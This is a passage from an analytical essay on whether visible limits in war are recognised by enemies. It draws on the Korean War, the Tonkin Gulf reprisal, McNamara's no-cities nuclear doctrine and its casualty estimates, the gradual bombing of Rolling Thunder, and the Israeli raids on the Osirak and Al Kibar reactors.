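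Schelling found no particular incident that had provoked the Chinese, and concluded that they had intervened mainly to stop the Americans from conquering all of Korea. Beijing could see that the United States was destroying a government allied with China and that American troops would soon reach the Chinese border. American restraint in the air changed neither fact. The order about the bridges came after China had sent its troops, so at most it helped keep the war out of China from then on.

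The parallel was as easy to recognise as the river, but North Korean, UN and Chinese armies all crossed it during the war's first year. The front settled near it only after each side had tried and failed to take the whole country. Armies apparently stop at a conspicuous line when they no longer expect to gain much by going further.

There was little restraint inside Korea. Schelling compared the density of fire and manpower to that of the two world wars. The historian Bruce Cumings counts 635,000 tons of American bombs dropped there, more than the United States dropped in the whole Pacific theatre of the Second World War.

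The limits inside Korea also loosened. The order of November 1950 had protected the hydroelectric plants on the Yalu. In June 1952, with armistice talks stalled, American aircraft attacked North Korea's hydroelectric plants, including the large one at Suiho on the Yalu, and cut off most of the country's electricity. In May 1953 they breached irrigation dams, and the floods damaged railway lines and rice fields.

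The river remained the limit for bombing until the armistice of July 1953, although American fighter pilots sometimes chased MiGs across it. Schelling would have predicted roughly this pattern. Washington could stop sparing the power plants without crossing any line on the map, while bombing Manchuria would have been an unmistakable change. But bombing Manchuria would also have risked reprisals against Japan and Pusan and perhaps brought the Soviet Union openly into the war. North Korea had no comparable way to retaliate for the loss of its dams. The limit may have held because the river was conspicuous or because crossing it was dangerous, and the Korean War alone is not enough to tell which.

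### The Tonkin Gulf reprisal

An attacker can also make a limit visible by matching its targets to what the enemy has just done. Schelling's main example was an American raid on North Vietnam in August 1964. On 2 August, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin, and on 4 August the United States reported a second attack. About twelve hours later, 64 carrier aircraft struck naval installations in five North Vietnamese ports. They reportedly destroyed or seriously damaged about half of the 50 torpedo boats there and set fire to a petroleum depot. President Lyndon Johnson said the United States wanted no wider war.

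Schelling thought that the choice of targets conveyed the limits of the American reprisal more precisely than the speech did. The raid hit the kind of boat that had attacked the destroyer, and it was over quickly. The same amount of damage to North Vietnam's army or air force would have had a different meaning. If the Americans had waited a week, or returned day after day, the North Vietnamese would have found it harder to distinguish the reprisal from an opportunistic campaign. He compared the raid to the way a farmer ties a dead chicken around the neck of the dog that killed it. A matched reprisal connects the punishment to the offence, which gives the enemy some basis for predicting what will happen if it behaves differently.

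He was less sure that governments have good reasons for matching their reprisals to the provocation. Officials may do so because it saves them from choosing among a hundred possible responses, or because bureaucracies like neat, legalistic arguments. He also acknowledged that the events might not have been as clear to the North Vietnamese as they later were to American senators.

The limits were probably much less plain to Hanoi, because the second attack almost certainly never happened. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency, reached that conclusion in a study that the agency declassified in 2005. Matching a reprisal to a provocation works only if both sides agree on what the provocation was. Hanoi knew that its boats had not attacked on 4 August, so the raid punished it for something it had not done. South Vietnamese commandos working with the Americans had also attacked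 the North Vietnamese coast shortly before the first incident, so Hanoi could see the destroyer as part of those attacks and the air raid as a further escalation.

Schelling's evidence that the raid was fitting came mostly from the United States. All but one of the 33 members of two Senate committees approved of it. He acknowledged that the enemy's judgment mattered most, but he had no evidence of what that judgment was.

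Even if Hanoi had understood the reprisal perfectly, it would have learned little about American aims in the wider war. It could have learned that it would lose boats if it attacked American ships, without learning what the United States would accept in South Vietnam. By the spring of 1965 American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam regularly. *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002) reports that the threats and bombing of 1964 and 1965 resembled the models of Schelling and Kahn so closely that some people suspected officials of applying them deliberately. If officials did, they were relying on Hanoi to interpret the raids as American theorists expected.

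## Can sparing cities keep a nuclear war limited?

In May and June 1962, two years before the Tonkin Gulf raid, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed using target choice as a message in a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. He suggested that even such a war could be limited if each side attacked the other's forces and spared its cities. His proposal became known as the no-cities doctrine.

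### The bargain over cities

McNamara had inherited the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the first comprehensive American plan for nuclear war, which dated from 1960. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also lists an estimated 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles among the dead. The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) reports that top commanders and White House scientists had objected to so much destruction. The plan also appalled McNamara. According to a story that circulated in the Pentagon, a civilian adviser heard a general describe the plan and replied, "All you have is a sort of horrible spasm." The journalist Stewart Alsop printed the story alongside an interview with McNamara in December 1962, in an article preserved as the CIA's *The Stewart Alsop Article in the Saturday Evening Post*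 (1962).

Under a plan that struck Soviet cities at the outset, Soviet leaders would have no reason to spare American ones. McNamara presented an alternative privately to NATO ministers in Athens in May and publicly at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor in June. In *The No-Cities Doctrine*, McNamara (1962) said the main objective in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's forces, not its civilian population. Strategists call this counterforce.

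If the Soviet Union attacked, the United States would strike back at military targets such as missile sites and bomber bases. It would hold back enough weapons to destroy Soviet society later. Missile submarines suited this role because an enemy could hardly attack them. Soviet cities would then be hostages, safe for as long as American cities were. McNamara called this "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities."

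The bargain also required one government to control all the Western weapons. A British or French missile fired at Moscow could end it, no matter which cities Washington had spared. McNamara told his audience that small independent nuclear forces were dangerous and lacked credibility. *Promise and Power* (Shapley, 1993) recounts that London and Paris were outraged because they thought Washington wanted to take control of their weapons away from them.

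### The casualty estimates of 1962

McNamara argued that the doctrine could save tens of millions of lives. His figures match those in a preliminary Pentagon table from February 1962, *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1962), which estimated deaths from a Soviet first strike.

| Soviet targets | American dead (millions) | West European dead (millions) |
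|---|---|---|
| Military and urban-industrial | 75 | 115 |
| Military only, with ground bursts | 56 | 85 |
| Military only, with airbursts over unprotected targets | 25 | 15 |

McNamara compared 75 million American dead with 25 million. In the middle row of the table, the Soviet Union spares the cities but explodes its warheads on the ground, which would cancel most of the reduction in American deaths. The table's estimates are also based on about 80% of Americans having improvised protection from fallout, the radioactive debris that settles downwind of an explosion. Without that protection, American deaths would rise by 50 to 80%.

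### Why the bargain might fail

Moscow publicly rejected the rules. Thomas Wolfe, a RAND Corporation analyst, surveyed Soviet military writing for the US Air Force in *Soviet Strategy at the Crossroads* (1964). He found a consistent refusal to accept restraint in targeting, and a doctrine that called for destroying military and civilian targets together. But the incentive McNamara described did not depend on a Soviet promise. A government that threatens to destroy everything may still hesitate while its own cities are intact, and it has good reason to hide that hesitation beforehand, since the threat helps deter an attack. Wolfe noticed that Soviet writers were sensitive to the suggestion that their strategy was less humane, but this is weak evidence that they would have behaved differently in a war.

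Many military targets are in or near cities, which complicates a rule that spares cities, even though such a rule looks like a natural focal point. Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986), in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, listed bomber or tanker aircraft based outside Chicago, Phoenix, Sacramento and several other American cities. They calculated that one-megaton airbursts over 99 strategic nuclear targets could kill more than 10 million people. An attacker could leave out the bases nearest to cities, but the forces there would remain intact. The defender could build its bases away from cities, as supporters of MAIM have proposed for data centres. In a crisis, though, the defender may move forces closer to cities. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States dispersed bombers to 40 civilian airports, many near major cities.

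Distance from the target gives little protection from fallout. The surest way to destroy a missile in a hardened underground silo was to explode a warhead at or near the ground, which throws up huge amounts of radioactive soil. Alsop reported estimates of more than 70 million American deaths from fallout alone in a no-cities war. McNamara's answer was a national shelter programme, which Pentagon studies suggested might reduce deaths to about 10% of the population. The United States never built one on the scale those estimates required.

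Both sides would also need leaders who could still give orders. The Defense Department's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* records McNamara's view in February 1962 that the American command system must survive an attack. The Pentagon added spare communications and electronic locks against unauthorised firing. But the bargain also needed a working Soviet command, because someone in Moscow had to notice that the cities were standing and order Soviet forces to hold back. American planners had a strong military reason to destroy that command, since killing commanders can reduce an enemy's ability to fight. Doing so might also leave nobody to bargain with. According to Burr's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War*, an official study warned years later that sparing the Soviet command could "facilitate enemy retaliation".

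### The resemblance to a first strike

According to Shapley, the most damaging objection was that McNamara sounded as though he were planning to attack first. Missiles that can destroy other missiles are most useful before the enemy has fired, because after a Soviet attack many American warheads would land on empty silos. A Soviet planner who saw the United States buying such weapons could reasonably doubt that it meant to wait.

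McNamara replied that the United States had no need to strike first, because enough of its forces would survive any surprise attack. It also had little to gain, since, as one of his advisers pointed out, even if an American strike destroyed nine-tenths of the Soviet force, the rest could still ruin the major cities of Europe and America.

The Pentagon's table partly supports him. Even if the United States struck without warning, a Soviet reply against American cities would kill 62 million Americans. If Moscow had usable warning, the reply would kill 85 million, more than a Soviet first strike on both cities and forces. But a Soviet reply limited to military targets would kill only 26 million, so an optimist could find some advantage in going first. Soviet leaders could not read the table and had to judge from the weapons and the speeches.

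McNamara told Alsop that better-protected Soviet missiles would make restraint more likely. A country that expects to get only one strike will probably aim it at everything, while a country whose missiles can survive an attack has time to wait and choose its targets. This argument is persuasive, but it undermines the military side of the doctrine, because it makes restraint most plausible when attacking missile sites would achieve least. The Pentagon's rule of thumb was that the Soviets would need eight missiles to destroy one protected American missile, and the United States would face much the same problem in attacking well-protected Soviet missiles.

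### Assured destruction and the return of limited options

McNamara soon retreated from the no-cities response. By December 1962 he was describing it as only one of several options and complaining that the press had overplayed it. *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) adds that the public feared talk of limited war would make nuclear weapons more likely to be used. McNamara came to emphasise "assured destruction" instead. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, he said that the United States must be able to absorb a full attack and still damage the attacker so badly that its society was no longer viable.

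The targets changed less than the speeches did. Burr describes a version of the SIOP, approved in 1964, that gave the president five options, three for striking first on warning of an attack and two for retaliation. Some were limited to military targets. But even the smallest option in later revisions used 2,500 warheads, according to the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*. Soviet leaders were unlikely to see an attack of that size as moderate, no matter which targets it spared.

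President Richard Nixon was also appalled when he was briefed on the plan in January 1969. Kissinger, by then his national security adviser, asked for much smaller attacks that could signal political intentions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected that a small attack on a few missile bases might make the Soviet Union launch its vulnerable weapons before a second wave could destroy them. An interagency study finished in January 1972 found no reliable evidence that Moscow had a plan to answer a limited attack with a limited one. The study recommended telling Soviet leaders directly about the limits, by hotline and public announcement, evidently because the planners doubted that the choice of targets alone would make those limits clear. It also recommended avoiding attacks that might weaken Soviet leaders' central control of nuclear weapons.

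Another review in 1973 was slightly more hopeful. Evidence including Warsaw Pact planning documents suggested that Moscow might be developing its own limited nuclear strategies, despite its public denials. But the reviewers could not guarantee that an enemy would read a limited attack as a signal to stop fighting.

Nixon ordered a wide range of limited nuclear options in January 1974. His directive said they should show a "desire to exercise restraint", according to a National Security Archive collection. That March, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, argued that the United States needed choices "other than suicide or surrender", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger’s Limited Nuclear Options* (2006).

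Even Kissinger worried that some of the new options were too timid. He feared that a mild strike would persuade the enemy to carry on or to answer in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*. The war plan finished in early 1976 still consisted mainly of large attacks, and truly small options came later.

### How many people would a limited attack kill?

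Schlesinger's case for limited options depended on the claim that a nuclear attack on military targets could kill relatively few civilians. When senators asked him on 4 March 1974 what he meant by few, he said 15,000, 20,000 or 25,000 casualties. Daugherty and colleagues found that he never explained where those numbers came from. Over the next 16 months the official estimates rose several hundredfold.

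| Date | Attack on the United States | Estimated American deaths | Missile silos destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1974 | Unspecified limited attack on military targets | 15,000–25,000 (casualties) | Not stated |
| September 1974 | One 1-megaton warhead per silo | About 800,000 | Not stated |
| July 1975 | Two 550-kiloton warheads per silo | 5.6 million | 42% |
| July 1975 | Two 1-megaton warheads per silo, plus bomber and submarine bases | 16.3 million | 57% |
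| July 1975 | Two 3-megaton warheads per silo | 18.3 million | 80% |

The September figure came from Pentagon computer calculations, and Schlesinger rounded it to about a million deaths. He expected another 500,000 deaths from attacks on bomber bases, and contrasted these numbers with 95 to 100 million deaths in an all-out attack. Some senators remained sceptical and asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, to examine the calculations.

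Its panel found that the Pentagon had assumed a strange attack that was not designed to destroy as many American missiles and bombers as possible. The Pentagon had also assumed that people would reach well-stocked shelters and stay there for 30 days. The panel asked for new calculations with surface explosions at the silos, heavier attacks around bomber bases and more realistic assumptions about shelter. These changes produced most of the increase. For a comprehensive attack on missile, bomber and submarine bases, the Pentagon's revised estimates ranged from 3.2 million to 16.3 million, and the low end still relied on optimistic assumptions about shelter.

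In Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War*, the physicists Frank von Hippel and Sidney Drell, who had served on the panel, considered the fallout from two one-megaton surface explosions at each of the 150 silos around Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. With an average wind of 20 miles an hour, fallout would be lethal to people indoors as far as the border between Illinois and Indiana. At 60 miles an hour, the lethal zone would reach Virginia. In one of the Pentagon's calculations, casualties were three times higher with typical March winds than with June winds. An attacker could therefore choose its targets precisely and still have little control over how many people it killed.

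In 1986 Daugherty and colleagues raised the estimate again, to between 13 and 34 million deaths. They included command posts, weapons stores and more naval ports as targets, and allowed for large fires, cancer deaths and greater human sensitivity to radiation. These are model results, and the wide range is a fair indication of how uncertain they are.

Schlesinger was right that attacks on forces would probably kill fewer people than attacks on cities. But the low death estimates were for attacks that achieved little militarily. An attack heavy enough to destroy most of the silos would kill millions, and even the heaviest one in the Pentagon's study left more than 200 land-based missiles intact, as well as the submarines at sea.

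### One target list, two readings

Suppose American warheads hit Soviet silos, bomber bases and submarine ports, but no cities. Washington believes it has kept to military targets and spared tens of millions of people, while Moscow sees an attempt to disarm it. Moscow then has a reason to fire its remaining weapons while it can, because they may be gone within the hour, and without them it will have no way to protect the cities that Washington has spared.

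Sparing Soviet cities would do little to show that the attacker's aims were limited, because an attacker that wanted to subjugate the Soviet Union would also destroy its missiles first and keep its cities as hostages.

Sparing the enemy's missiles would be a clearer sign of limited aims than sparing its cities, because an attacker seeking total victory would almost have to destroy the missiles. Drell and von Hippel raised a practical version of this point when they asked whether an air base, a naval base or a storage depot could serve as the target of a small response. Such a strike would leave the enemy fully able to retaliate. That is dangerous for the attacker, but it is also why the enemy might believe the strike was limited. I think this is the best case for limited nuclear options, though it does not answer Kissinger's fear that a small strike would invite another.

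More recent scholarship suggests that limited aims have become harder for an enemy to recognize. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that accurate, low-yield warheads exploding in the air could now destroy hardened silos with little fallout. If so, an attacker could spare civilians far more successfully than McNamara could have, but the enemy would have more reason to fear for its missiles. James Acton pointed out in 2018 that some radars and communications satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A state might attack them only to win a conventional battle, but its enemy might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

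## What happens when the target list grows step by step?

No government has used limited nuclear options in a war, but the United States used a similar method with conventional bombs against North Vietnam. Operation Rolling Thunder began on 2 March 1965, when American and South Vietnamese aircraft bombed an ammunition depot and a naval base in the south of North Vietnam. Over the next three and a half years, the bombing moved gradually north and Washington approved more kinds of target. It wanted North Vietnam to stop sending men and supplies to the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. It did not intend to invade the North, and it was anxious to avoid fighting China or the Soviet Union, which were arming the North.

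### The theory of gradual pressure

Officials in Washington expected the growing target list to influence Hanoi in two ways. Each new target would show that the United States was prepared to go further, and each target it still spared would give Hanoi something to lose. They thought of the spared sites as hostages, and at a conference in Honolulu in April 1965 they agreed not to "kill the hostage" by destroying the valuable sites around Hanoi. In July, McNamara told President Johnson that pressure on Hanoi came from the threat of future destruction, which Hanoi could avoid by negotiating, and not from the current level of bombing.

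McNamara's memorandum appears in *The Air War in North Vietnam*, a volume of the Pentagon Papers, the secret Defense Department history of the war that leaked in 1971. The same volume reports that officials accepted the military's view that gradual bombing would put less pressure on Hanoi than heavy bombing. They chose gradual bombing anyway because they feared that all-out bombing would widen the war and suggest much larger aims than they had.

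The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a heavy blow at the start and, according to the Pentagon Papers' *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, firmly believed it would weaken Hanoi's will. Most of the civilians who preferred gradual pressure were much less confident that bombing would change Hanoi's course at all.

The campaign also had three purposes, according to Parks (1982): to reduce the flow of men and supplies to the South, to raise South Vietnamese morale, and to punish Hanoi for its aggression. An attack on a railway bridge served all three, so Hanoi could not tell from the damage which one mattered most to Washington. American statements did not settle this, since officials told the public that the bombing was meant to hinder infiltration into the South, although in the first months they had chosen targets mainly for their psychological effect. Maxwell Taylor, the American ambassador in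 Saigon, complained in March 1965 that Washington was worrying too much about particular targets, and he thought any target would do as long as the attacks continued.

### How Washington released the targets

The Joint Chiefs kept a master list of major targets, which grew from 94 to 236 by the end of 1965. Washington picked a few new ones at a time, in weekly and later fortnightly packages that the Defense Department, the State Department and the White House had to approve. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* (2005) quotes an air commander who, in the early days, could not send an aircraft north without instructions on how many bombs it should carry and when it should arrive. If the weather was bad at that hour, he had to cancel the strike and start again. Johnson and his advisers made many of the final choices at Tuesday lunches, with no military officer present until late 1967.

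Pilots on "armed reconnaissance" had more freedom. They could attack trucks, trains and ferries they found on their own, but only in certain areas and within a weekly limit on flights.

In 1965 American aircraft generally stayed at least 30 nautical miles (about 55 kilometres) from the centre of Hanoi and 10 from the centre of Haiphong, the main port. They also kept 25 to 30 nautical miles from the Chinese border. These sanctuaries contained the sites that Hanoi seemed to value most. A CIA report in early 1966 found that the restrictions protected almost 80% of North Vietnam's small modern industrial economy and 75% of its population.

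The decision to bomb North Vietnam's main oil depots shows how slowly the target list could grow. The Joint Chiefs proposed a systematic attack on the country's oil stores in November 1965. McNamara recommended hitting seven of nine proposed sites the following March, but Johnson put off the decision because of political turmoil in South Vietnam. He approved the attack in late May, over the British prime minister's objections. Washington then waited for a Canadian envoy to finish a visit to Hanoi, delayed a day because of bad weather, and withdrew the order after a leak to the press. American aircraft attacked on 29 June 1966.

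| Date | Targets attacked for the first time |
|---|---|
| March 1965 | Ammunition depot and naval base in the south |
| June 1966 | Main oil depots at Hanoi and Haiphong |
| February 1967 | Inland waterways, with mines dropped from aircraft |
| March 1967 | Thai Nguyen iron and steel works |
| April 1967 | Two Haiphong power plants and two fighter airfields |
| May 1967 | Power plant about a mile from the centre of Hanoi |
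| October 1967 | Phuc Yen, the main fighter base |
| November 1967 | A Haiphong shipyard and Bac Mai airfield, near the centre of Hanoi |

Washington also paused the bombing from time to time to see whether Hanoi would negotiate. The first pause lasted five days in May 1965, and another began on Christmas Eve that year and lasted 37 days. After raids on Hanoi in December 1966 drew worldwide criticism over damage to civilian areas, Johnson tightened the rules again, banning attacks within 10 nautical miles of the city without his personal approval. He authorised several targets inside that circle in August 1967 but suspended attacks there less than two weeks later.

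Rolling Thunder escalated gradually, but it became a large campaign. By the time it ended, American fighters had flown 304,000 flights and B-52 heavy bombers had flown 2,380. North Vietnamese defences shot down more than 900 American aircraft. An official American review in 1969 estimated that air strikes had killed about 52,000 civilians in the North. Clodfelter (2015) estimates that Rolling Thunder and the campaigns of 1972 together dropped a million tons of bombs on North Vietnam.

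### What North Vietnam did with the time

North Vietnam had few air defences in early 1965. On 5 April, American reconnaissance found the first surface-to-air missile site under construction near Hanoi. The Joint Chiefs asked to bomb it before it was ready, but Washington did not act. John McNaughton, one of McNamara's senior officials, argued that sparing such sites would be "a signal to North Vietnam not to use them." On 24 July, a Soviet missile crew in North Vietnam shot down an American F-4C fighter.

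By 1968 North Vietnam had deployed 5,795 anti-aircraft guns. The guns shot down more aircraft than the missiles, partly because pilots who dived to avoid the missiles came within range of the guns. The North Vietnamese also put missile batteries inside the protected zones around Hanoi, where American pilots could rarely attack them. North Vietnam apparently recognised the edges of these zones well enough to use them, although they were arbitrary circles on American maps, the kind of limit that Schelling expected an enemy to have trouble recognising.

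North Vietnam also dispersed its oil. The strikes that began in June 1966 destroyed about 70% of the country's bulk storage within a month, but only 7% of its dispersed storage. Tankers waited off Haiphong and unloaded into barges, and more fuel arrived in drums that workers could hide along roads and waterways. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a staff study based on the Pentagon Papers, reports that by September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had found no sign of a fuel shortage and agreed that the oil strikes had failed.

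Several hundred thousand North Vietnamese repaired roads and built bypasses, and traffic moved at night. Hanoi's allies paid for much of the damage. The JASON group, scientists who advised the Pentagon, calculated in December 1967 that Hanoi had received almost $600 million in economic aid and $1 billion in military aid since the bombing began, more than four times its losses. The oil strikes had also helped Hanoi extract larger commitments from China and the Soviet Union.

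JASON's first study, in August 1966, had already found that planners overestimated the effects of the bombing and underestimated North Vietnam's ability to recover. The second study concluded that the bombing had "no measurable effect" on Hanoi's ability to support military operations in the South. More men and supplies were going south than before the campaign. The scientists also could not find any tangible effect on Hanoi's will to fight. The 1969 review reported that people had tolerated hardship better under daily bombing than after it stopped.

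### Was the bombing too slow?

American airmen blamed the restrictions for the poor results. In 1967 a Senate Armed Services subcommittee agreed, citing "overly restrictive controls" and gradualism. The foreword to Van Staaveren's *Gradual Failure* (2002), an official Air Force history, says the service had never operated with "so many restraints and to so little effect."

The airmen have a good case on air defences. The Americans could have destroyed the missile sites much more easily in 1965 than in 1967, and they lost aircraft and crews because of the delay. The airmen's case on oil is also plausible, because North Vietnam had expected the raids and begun to disperse its supplies. But tankers kept coming after the raids, so an earlier attack would probably have required closing Haiphong too, as the Joint Chiefs wanted. The CIA thought that even with the port closed, the land routes could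 carry enough for Hanoi to continue the war.

It thought so because the communist forces in the South needed only 10 to 15 truckloads of supplies a day, by American estimates in 1969. Air strikes destroyed between 20% and 35% of the supplies moving through Laos to the South, and Hanoi could replace the losses by sending a little more. North Vietnam also made few of its own weapons, so American aircraft could not cut off the supply by bombing its factories.

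In *Bombing to Win*, Robert Pape (1996) compared more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that bombing coerces an enemy by defeating its military strategy, not by hurting its economy, people or leaders. Guerrillas who choose when to fight and live largely off the land need few supplies that bombers could cut off. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, Pape found no evidence that the heavier bombing of 1967 would have worked better in 1965. The comparison is not entirely fair to the airmen, since North Vietnam had adapted by 1967. But they have no successful trial to cite, and the article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which strongly criticises gradualism, concedes that perhaps no amount of bombing would have been enough.

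Gradual pressure also depended on Hanoi valuing what Washington spared. Modern industry produced only about 12% of North Vietnam's output, and the Joint Chiefs' first target list included only eight industrial sites. American analysts assumed that a poor country would be especially reluctant to lose factories it had built through years of sacrifice. But Hanoi abandoned many of the ruins and carried on, because it was fighting to unite Vietnam under its rule, and that mattered much more to it than a few power stations.

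### Mixed signals

Even a government that cared about the hostages would have had trouble following American policy. Thies (1980) argues in *When Governments Collide* that the policy relied on three assumptions that failed in practice: that rising pressure would force Hanoi to comply, that officials could coordinate words and deeds into a clear message, and that they could turn force on and off at will.

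The start of Rolling Thunder illustrates the trouble with timing. Johnson scheduled the first strike for 20 February 1965, but a coup attempt in Saigon delayed it, and bad weather then stopped another strike. The first raid carried out was officially Rolling Thunder V. A few weeks earlier, Washington had cancelled a naval patrol to avoid provoking anyone while the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was in Hanoi. But after the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku, the United States bombed the North during Kosygin's visit.

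The May 1965 bombing pause was equally confused. The American ambassador in Moscow tried to give his North Vietnamese counterpart a message explaining it, but the counterpart refused to see him and the Soviet foreign ministry would not pass the message on. The North Vietnamese embassy returned a written copy, apparently unopened. Hanoi almost certainly knew the contents through other channels, and denounced the pause as a trick. On 18 May, a few hours after the bombing resumed, a North Vietnamese official in Paris seemed to hint at softer terms. Later American enquiries failed to establish whether he had meant it.

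The heavy raids on Hanoi in December 1966 came while contacts through Polish diplomats looked promising. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's study, bombing might have contributed to the failure of those contacts and of two others. In September 1967 Washington called off an attack on Phuc Yen airbase because the State Department had promised a visiting European dignitary that he could land there safely. Any political message the North Vietnamese saw in the base's survival would have been a misreading.

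These episodes may explain some missed chances to talk, but even with better coordination, Hanoi would have faced demands it did not want to accept. According to the Pentagon Papers, the American terms of early 1965 amounted to surrender from Hanoi's point of view. Washington saw its aims as limited because it would leave North Vietnam alone, but Hanoi regarded the South as part of its own country.

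The growing list also made the remaining limits less credible. After Washington bombed oil depots and then power plants, which it had previously spared, Hanoi had little reason to think the next limit would last. The same problem arose in the widening exchanges of July 2026 in the Iran war.

### The campaigns of 1972

In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. President Nixon mined Haiphong harbour and ordered Operation Linebacker, which ran from May to October and attacked many targets that Johnson had restricted for years. In December, after peace talks stalled, B-52s bombed the Hanoi and Haiphong areas for eleven days in Linebacker II. Hanoi signed a peace agreement in Paris the next month. Many airmen took this as proof that heavy bombing could have won the war in 1965. *The Strategic Significance of Linebacker II* notes that this view dominated Air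 Force thinking until the late 1980s.

But by 1972 the enemy was fighting with tanks and artillery, which consume far more fuel and ammunition than guerrillas do, so there were more supplies for bombing to cut off, as Pape's theory would predict. Nixon was also asking Hanoi for much less than Johnson had. McNamara's conditions for a favourable settlement in 1965 had included the withdrawal of North Vietnamese troops from the South, while the Paris agreement let them stay as the Americans left.

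*Breaker of Armies*, an article in the journal International Security, argues that the Linebacker campaigns were largely ineffective both in stopping the invasion and in forcing concessions. It gives most of the credit to close air support, meaning attacks on enemy troops in battle. If that is right, 1972 supports Pape's view that air power works by defeating the enemy's military strategy, but it is weaker evidence for the value of bombing supply lines far behind the front. Either way, the comparison does not show that a faster Rolling Thunder would have succeeded.

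### Containing the war and coercing Hanoi

Containing a war, which means keeping other countries out of it and the fighting within bounds, is different from coercing an enemy into doing something it would prefer not to do. Rolling Thunder failed to coerce Hanoi into giving up the war in the South. Hanoi decided to begin talks in 1968, after Johnson stopped the attacks on most of the North, and the desire to end the bombing probably played some part in that decision, but Hanoi made no fundamental concession.

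The attempt to contain the war went better. China and the Soviet Union never openly entered it, although an estimated 40,000 Chinese helped maintain North Vietnam's roads and railways, and Soviet crews fired missiles at American aircraft. As they had with Soviet pilots in Korea, the governments involved did not treat this as a reason to fight one another directly. The war did not spread even in August 1967, when the Chinese shot down two American aircraft that had strayed over China.

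It is harder to tell which of the American limits kept China out. In July 1965 American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether Chinese fighters would join the battle from bases in China if the United States attacked airfields, missile sites and the supply routes from China. The State Department thought it more likely than not, the CIA put the chances at about even, and the military agencies thought it unlikely. Over the next two years American aircraft attacked many such targets, and China stayed out. By February 1968 William Bundy, a senior State Department official, expected an unacceptable Chinese or Soviet reaction only to an invasion of the North.

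The American promise not to invade North Vietnam was probably more important in keeping China and the Soviet Union out of the war than sparing any particular depot or airfield. In Warsaw in February 1965, a week before the first Rolling Thunder raid, American diplomats told the Chinese that the United States had no aggressive intentions towards North Vietnam. China had entered the Korean War when American troops were approaching its border, and this time none did. The slow pace of the bombing may also have helped, because it gave Beijing and Moscow time to see that each new target was not the start of an invasion. Mining Haiphong might have been more dangerous in 1965 than in 1972, when Nixon did it and neither power intervened. By then he had visited Beijing, and both governments wanted better relations with Washington.

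The assurances that helped to contain the war also made it harder to coerce Hanoi. Johnson repeatedly told North Vietnam's leaders that he did not mean to destroy them, and American aircraft never targeted the government buildings in the centre of the capital. A government that expects to survive can accept many other losses. By late May 1967 the CIA estimated that the bombing had knocked out 87% of North Vietnam's electricity capacity. Washington had by then destroyed much of what it had once spared as leverage, and it was unwilling to attack the cities themselves or close the port of Haiphong.

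## Is a strike on one weapons facility taken as limited?

Israel has twice destroyed an enemy's nuclear reactor in a single raid and then stopped, whereas Rolling Thunder's target list grew for more than three years. The raids hit Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981 and Syria's reactor at Al Kibar on 6 September 2007. Neither government responded with force, so the two raids are the most promising evidence that an enemy can accept a strike on a weapons facility as limited.

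### The two raids

| | Osirak | Al Kibar |
|---|---|---|
| Target | French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, not yet running | Undeclared reactor under construction in eastern Syria, reportedly with North Korean help |
| Force used | Eight F-16 fighters with F-15 escorts, in an attack lasting under two minutes | About seven F-15 fighters with F-16 escorts |
| Deaths | Reportedly ten Iraqi soldiers and one French technician | Ten North Koreans, by unconfirmed reports |
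| Spared | Iraq's government, cities, army bases and oil industry | Syria's government, cities, missiles and chemical weapons |
| Israeli statement | Public announcement the next day | No official acknowledgement until March 2018 |
| Response | Complaint to the United Nations, no military reply | Denial that the site was nuclear, no military reply |

Both raids were easy to interpret as limited. Each targeted government knew what the bombed building was for, and no second wave followed. Osirak was only 17 kilometres from Baghdad, so aircraft that could reach the reactor could also have bombed a ministry there. In Syria, Israel also destroyed a single radar station.

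Iran had attacked the same Iraqi site earlier, in September 1980, days after the Iran-Iraq War began. Two Iranian jets damaged buildings around the reactor while two others bombed Baghdad's main power station, leaving the city without electricity for nearly two days. So Iraq had no reason to think that Iran cared only about the reactor.

Israel also drew attention to its precautions. In its *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, the government said it attacked before the reactor started up because a later strike would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad, and that it chose a Sunday so that the 100 to 150 foreign experts would be away. It also reported that no foreign experts were hurt, although a French technician had died. Trying to spare French and Italian engineers was probably better evidence of the relations Israel wanted with Europe than of its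 aims toward Iraq.

Neither raid was completely isolated. In April 1979 Israeli agents had damaged the reactor's cores while the cores awaited shipment in France, according to the political scientist Dan Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005). After rebels overthrew the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024, Israel bombed the entrances to a store of nuclear material known as Site 99. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel threatened to bomb it again if the material stayed there. But the Site 99 bombing came 17 years after the Al Kibar raid, and in the weeks when Assad had to decide whether to fight, he saw only one attack.

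### An announcement and a silence

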